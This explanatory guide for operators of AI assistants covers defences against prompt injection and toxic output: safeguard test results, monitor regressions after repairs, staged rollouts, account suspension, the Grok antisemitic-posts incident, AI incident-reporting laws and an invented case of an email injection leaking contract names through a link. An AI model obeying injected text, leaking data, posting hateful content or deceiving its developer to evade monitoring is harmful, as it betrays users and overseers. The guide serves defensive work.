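| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0 | 11.1 | 2.4 |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0 | 7.6 | 1.4 |

The original safeguards stopped only about one in twenty of the attacks that would have worked on Opus 4.5, while the improved ones stopped more than four fifths. An operator that tested the model only with the original safeguards on would have seen a 7.6% attack success rate and might have credited the safeguards with much of the protection. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* gives a success rate below 0.08% for the current configuration with Opus 4.8. These tests combine techniques already known to work, so they are weaker evidence of how well the defenses handle new ones.

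Repairs can also make a monitor miss attacks it used to catch. After the safety company Apollo Research attacked Claude Code's auto mode, Anthropic strengthened the check, mainly by giving it more information about the code and systems it protects. Apollo then tested it on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. According to Anthropic, the new version caught about half the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across all of Apollo's attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Operators should therefore rerun old attacks after every repair.

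Comparing a model with and without a safeguard tells us little about the safeguard once the model resists nearly every attack by itself. Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator commissioned by Anthropic, ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each. Recent Claude models failed in an average of 0.09% of attempts with no extra safeguards and in none with auto mode, which is too few failures to measure how much auto mode contributes. The effect was clearer for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where an automatic review of actions reduced the attack success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%. OpenAI has since released a new version of that review.

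### Settings and functions for each client

Some findings require changing what a particular client can do, but not the model or the detector. A law firm and a games studio, for example, need different filters, so a single rule would not suit both.

Anthropic's instructions for its action check have one part that is fixed for all clients and three that clients can edit. The editable parts cover which systems the client trusts, which actions to block and which exceptions to allow. Clients can also add "hard deny" rules, which apply even when one of their own users asks for the action. An operator that filters toxic output could do the same, for example by letting the novelists' service switch off the filter for threats in fiction but not the filter for threats against a real person. Whenever a client loosens a setting, the log should record who did it and when.

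Restricting what a model can do works even against attacks that no detector recognises. Anthropic blocks its browser agent from pornography and known piracy sites, and the agent asks before opening a financial site. The browser extension is off by default for organisations that have enabled settings for US health-privacy law. If an administrator turns it on, it still blocks all sites by default until someone allows specific sites or changes that setting. Other business clients can restrict the extension to a list of sites or turn it off.

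OpenAI's Atlas has a "logged out mode", in which the agent works without the user's account credentials. It also has a "Watch Mode", which Fortune (2025) describes as keeping users aware and in control on sensitive sites. Logging out removes one of the conditions for the Copilot attack, since an agent without access to a mailbox can't leak its contents. A logged-out agent also can't answer the user's email, so this mode is better suited to searching for flights than to office work.

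The operator should revise the usage rules if reviewers keep confirming alarms about something the rules don't mention, or keep rejecting alarms about something the rules forbid for no good reason. It should give the revised rules a new version number and tell clients about the change before enforcing it.

### Warnings and suspensions

Before acting against an account, the operator has to establish who wrote the offending text. An indirect injection sets off the alarm in the victim's session, so suspending that user would punish the person whose email the attacker was trying to steal. If the poisoned text came from another account on the same platform, such as the three-day-old one that posted the kettle review, the operator should investigate that account.

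Counting alarms is a bad way to find users who write injections or jailbreaks themselves, because it tends to catch heavy users. Suppose an operator suspends anyone who triggers three alarms in a month, and its detector flags 0.05% of harmless messages. A client who sends 10,000 harmless messages a month can expect five false alarms and, if errors are independent, has an 88% chance of being suspended. For a client who sends 100, the chance is about one in 50,000. In practice, errors cluster, which puts clients such as security teams at even greater risk.

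A fairer sequence starts with a reviewer who reads the flagged messages in context:

- After one confirmed violation with little potential for harm, the operator sends a warning that quotes the rule and identifies the message.
- If the user continues, it removes the function they are abusing, such as file access or image generation.
- It suspends the account after repeated confirmed violations, or immediately if the user is causing serious harm. Hundreds of slight variations on one forbidden prompt are good evidence of intent.
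- Someone who didn't make the first decision hears the appeal, with the logged messages and policy version to hand.

When the client is a business with thousands of users, suspending its account cuts off all of them. The operator should first ask the business to act against the user responsible, and restrict the whole account only if the business refuses or the attack is still under way. To make this possible, the log must include an identifier for each end user, which can be a code instead of a name.

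### Staged release and rollback

Anthropic first released auto mode as a research preview for Team customers, warning in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that it might block harmless actions and allow some risky ones. On August 14, 2026, it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, while large organisations still had to opt in. In late October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its other Claude applications on those plans. It also opened its browser extension to all Max subscribers, citing the improved results on injection.

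A stage is useful only if it is large enough to reveal the fault. Suppose a model writes a million answers a day, one in 10,000 of them abusive, and a new version triples that rate. The next table assumes that the operator finds every abusive answer and rolls back when the day's count reaches a limit:

| Share of traffic on the new version | Abusive answers expected at the old rate | At the tripled rate | Limit | Chance of catching the fault in a day | Chance of a needless rollback in a day |
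|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 3 | 4 | 35% | 2% |
| 10% | 10 | 30 | 20 | 98% | 0.3% |

With 1% of traffic, the operator would need several days to draw a conclusion. Moving to 10% gives an answer sooner but exposes ten times as many people to the fault. Neither stage is likely to be enough for a rare and dangerous fault, so the criteria should also include single events, such as one confirmed leak of private data.

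The operator should write down these limits before release, along with the name of someone who can order a rollback at night. Otherwise a team that has spent months on an update will find reasons to wait for more data. OpenAI took about 24 hours to restore the earlier GPT-4o, so the operator also needs faster options than a full rollback, such as switching off a tool or going back to an old system prompt, which can take minutes.

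### Grok's antisemitic posts

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to public posts on the social network X. On July 8, 2025, it praised Adolf Hitler, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI apologised and gave its explanation late that Friday.

xAI blamed an update to software that runs before the language model, and said the model itself was not the cause. In a statement quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), xAI said obsolete code had made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones. The update was active for 16 hours. xAI removed the code and restructured the system, and its statement also mentioned a new system prompt. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot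 posts antisemitic, extremist content* reports that Grok's X account was frozen on Tuesday evening, but people could still talk to the chatbot privately.

A few days earlier, over the July 4 weekend, xAI had also changed Grok's public instructions, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). Czopek thinks both Grok's instructions and the material it draws on likely contributed. The timing fits xAI's explanation somewhat better, because the worst posts came on the day of the faulty update, days after the new instruction. But the instruction may have made the model more likely to imitate what it read. xAI could separate the two causes by replaying the same posts with only the old code restored, then with only the instruction, then with both.

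If xAI is right, restoring an earlier language model would not have fixed the fault. An operator needs a separate switch for each part of the system, including the code that selects what the model reads. Freezing public replies while leaving private chat open was reasonable if the fault affected only the public bot.

Public replies are also easier to check than a chat because nobody watches them appear word by word, so a detector can scan the complete text before it is posted. A rule that suspends posting after a few confirmed hateful replies could have shortened those 16 hours considerably, if the detector was independent of the code at fault.

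### When the law requires a report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, effective January 1, 2027, require developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents". Frontier models are those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A company that builds an assistant on another company's model has no reporting duty under either law.

The definitions are nearly identical in California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). A critical safety incident is one of the following:

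- someone steals, alters or gains access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, which causes death or injury;
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

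A catastrophic risk involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a model helping with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

Developers have 15 days from discovery to report an incident in California and 72 hours in New York, where the period can start once the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe an incident has occurred. In both states, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must report it within 24 hours to a suitable authority, such as the police. The public can also report incidents, in California through a portal that Cal OES links to in *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The reports are confidential, but California must publish an anonymised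 summary every year from 2027, according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack.

The EU AI Act defines serious incidents more broadly, and *Article 73* requires providers of high-risk systems to report them to the authorities. The definition, which the law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes, covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. The firm says many of these terms are vague or undefined. According to Hunton's summary, the European Commission's draft guidance counts wrong classifications, large drops in accuracy and unexpected behaviour among possible malfunctions, but providers must report a malfunction only if it leads to one of the listed harms.

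The reporting duty in Article 73 was due to apply from August 2, 2026. In 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules, and the delay has since become law. According to National Law Review, the rules will now apply to stand-alone systems, such as recruitment software, from December 2, 2027. Providers would need to check the amended text to see whether the reporting duty was also delayed.

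Since August 2025, providers of the largest general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", have had a separate duty to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" (Article 55, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*).

Few injections or toxic answers would meet these definitions. The following are readings of the legal texts, and no court has tested them:

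| Event | California and New York | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| A poisoned review triggers a $5 payment | No | No |
| An injected email makes an office assistant leak files | No, unless the leak is part of a catastrophe | Usually no |
| A falsified record leads a medical agent to recommend a dose that seriously harms a patient | Only if this counts as losing control of a frontier model | Yes, if the agent is a high-risk system |
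| A recruitment system insults applicants of one ethnicity and rejects them | No | Probably, as a breach of fundamental-rights rules |
| A public chatbot praises Hitler for 16 hours | No | Unclear |
| An injection turns an unsupervised frontier agent to a cyberattack that costs $2 billion | Yes | Probably, if the model or system is covered |

A leak of personal data may still have to be reported under EU data protection law, generally within 72 hours, whether or not AI was involved. Contracts often set shorter deadlines for telling clients. For all of these deadlines, the operator needs a record of when its staff first knew enough to suspect an incident.

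### One case from first alarm to closure

The following case is invented. An operator runs an office assistant for 40 companies, and its injection detector has a threshold of 0.80.

| When | Decision | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1, 09:14 | The application drops an email, answers from the others and notifies the user | The detector's score, 0.93 |
| 09:31 | A reviewer confirms an injection | The user asked for a summary; hidden text in the email orders a link containing the names of open contracts |
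| 09:50 | The reviewer declares a campaign | A search for the link's domain finds 11 more emails in nine days; the detector flagged eight and passed three, with scores from 0.58 to 0.74 |
| 10:05 | The operator removes links to unfamiliar domains from all answers | In a test copy of the system, one of the three emails produces the link in 7 of 10 runs; about 2% of ordinary answers contain links that the rule would remove |
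| 11:30 | The operator informs one client | One delivered answer contained the link, with 14 contract names; the client's network log has no visit to the domain |
| 15:00 | A lawyer decides that no AI law requires a report, and checks data protection law and the contract | The time of discovery, the names in the link, and the lack of any sign that the attacker received them |
| Days 2–4 | Engineers retrain the detector | 300 variants in 12 families, of which four families (100 variants) stay out of training |
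| Day 5 | The operator approves a trial | With the link rule off, 41 of the 100 reserved attacks succeed with the old detector and 6 with the new one; false alarms rise from 12 to 15 per 10,000 harmless emails |
| Day 8 | The new detector checks 10% of traffic, or 10,000 emails a day | A written limit: return to the old detector if reviewers reject more than 30 of its alarms in a day |
| Day 15 | The new detector checks all traffic, and each client gets a list of permitted link domains | Seven days below the limit; attacks adapted to the new detector succeed 14 times in 100 without the link rule and never with it |
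| Day 45 | The operator closes the case | No further links in delivered answers; no injection in a random audit of 2,000 unflagged emails from outside senders |

The operator could have discovered the campaign more than a week earlier. The detector had flagged eight of the emails and the application had dropped each one as intended, but nobody reviewed the alarms because each seemed to need no further action. Grouping alarms by link domain or sender would have brought them to a reviewer's attention after the second or third email.

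Lowering the threshold to 0.55 on the first day would have caught the three missed emails. In the operator's tests, it would also have flagged 1.1% of harmless emails instead of 0.12%, or about 1,100 a day instead of 120. The link rule was a better emergency measure because it removed a few links from answers and did not affect the emails. The adapted attacks justify keeping a version of the rule permanently.

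The user who received the link keeps full access because they only asked for a summary. The 12 emails and their variants go into the permanent test set, and the four reserved families stay marked as unsuitable for training.

An audit that finds no injections in 2,000 emails is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.15%, or as many as 150 injections a day at 100,000 emails a day. The operator therefore keeps running a daily search for the attacker's domain and hidden wording, and reopens the case if there is any match.
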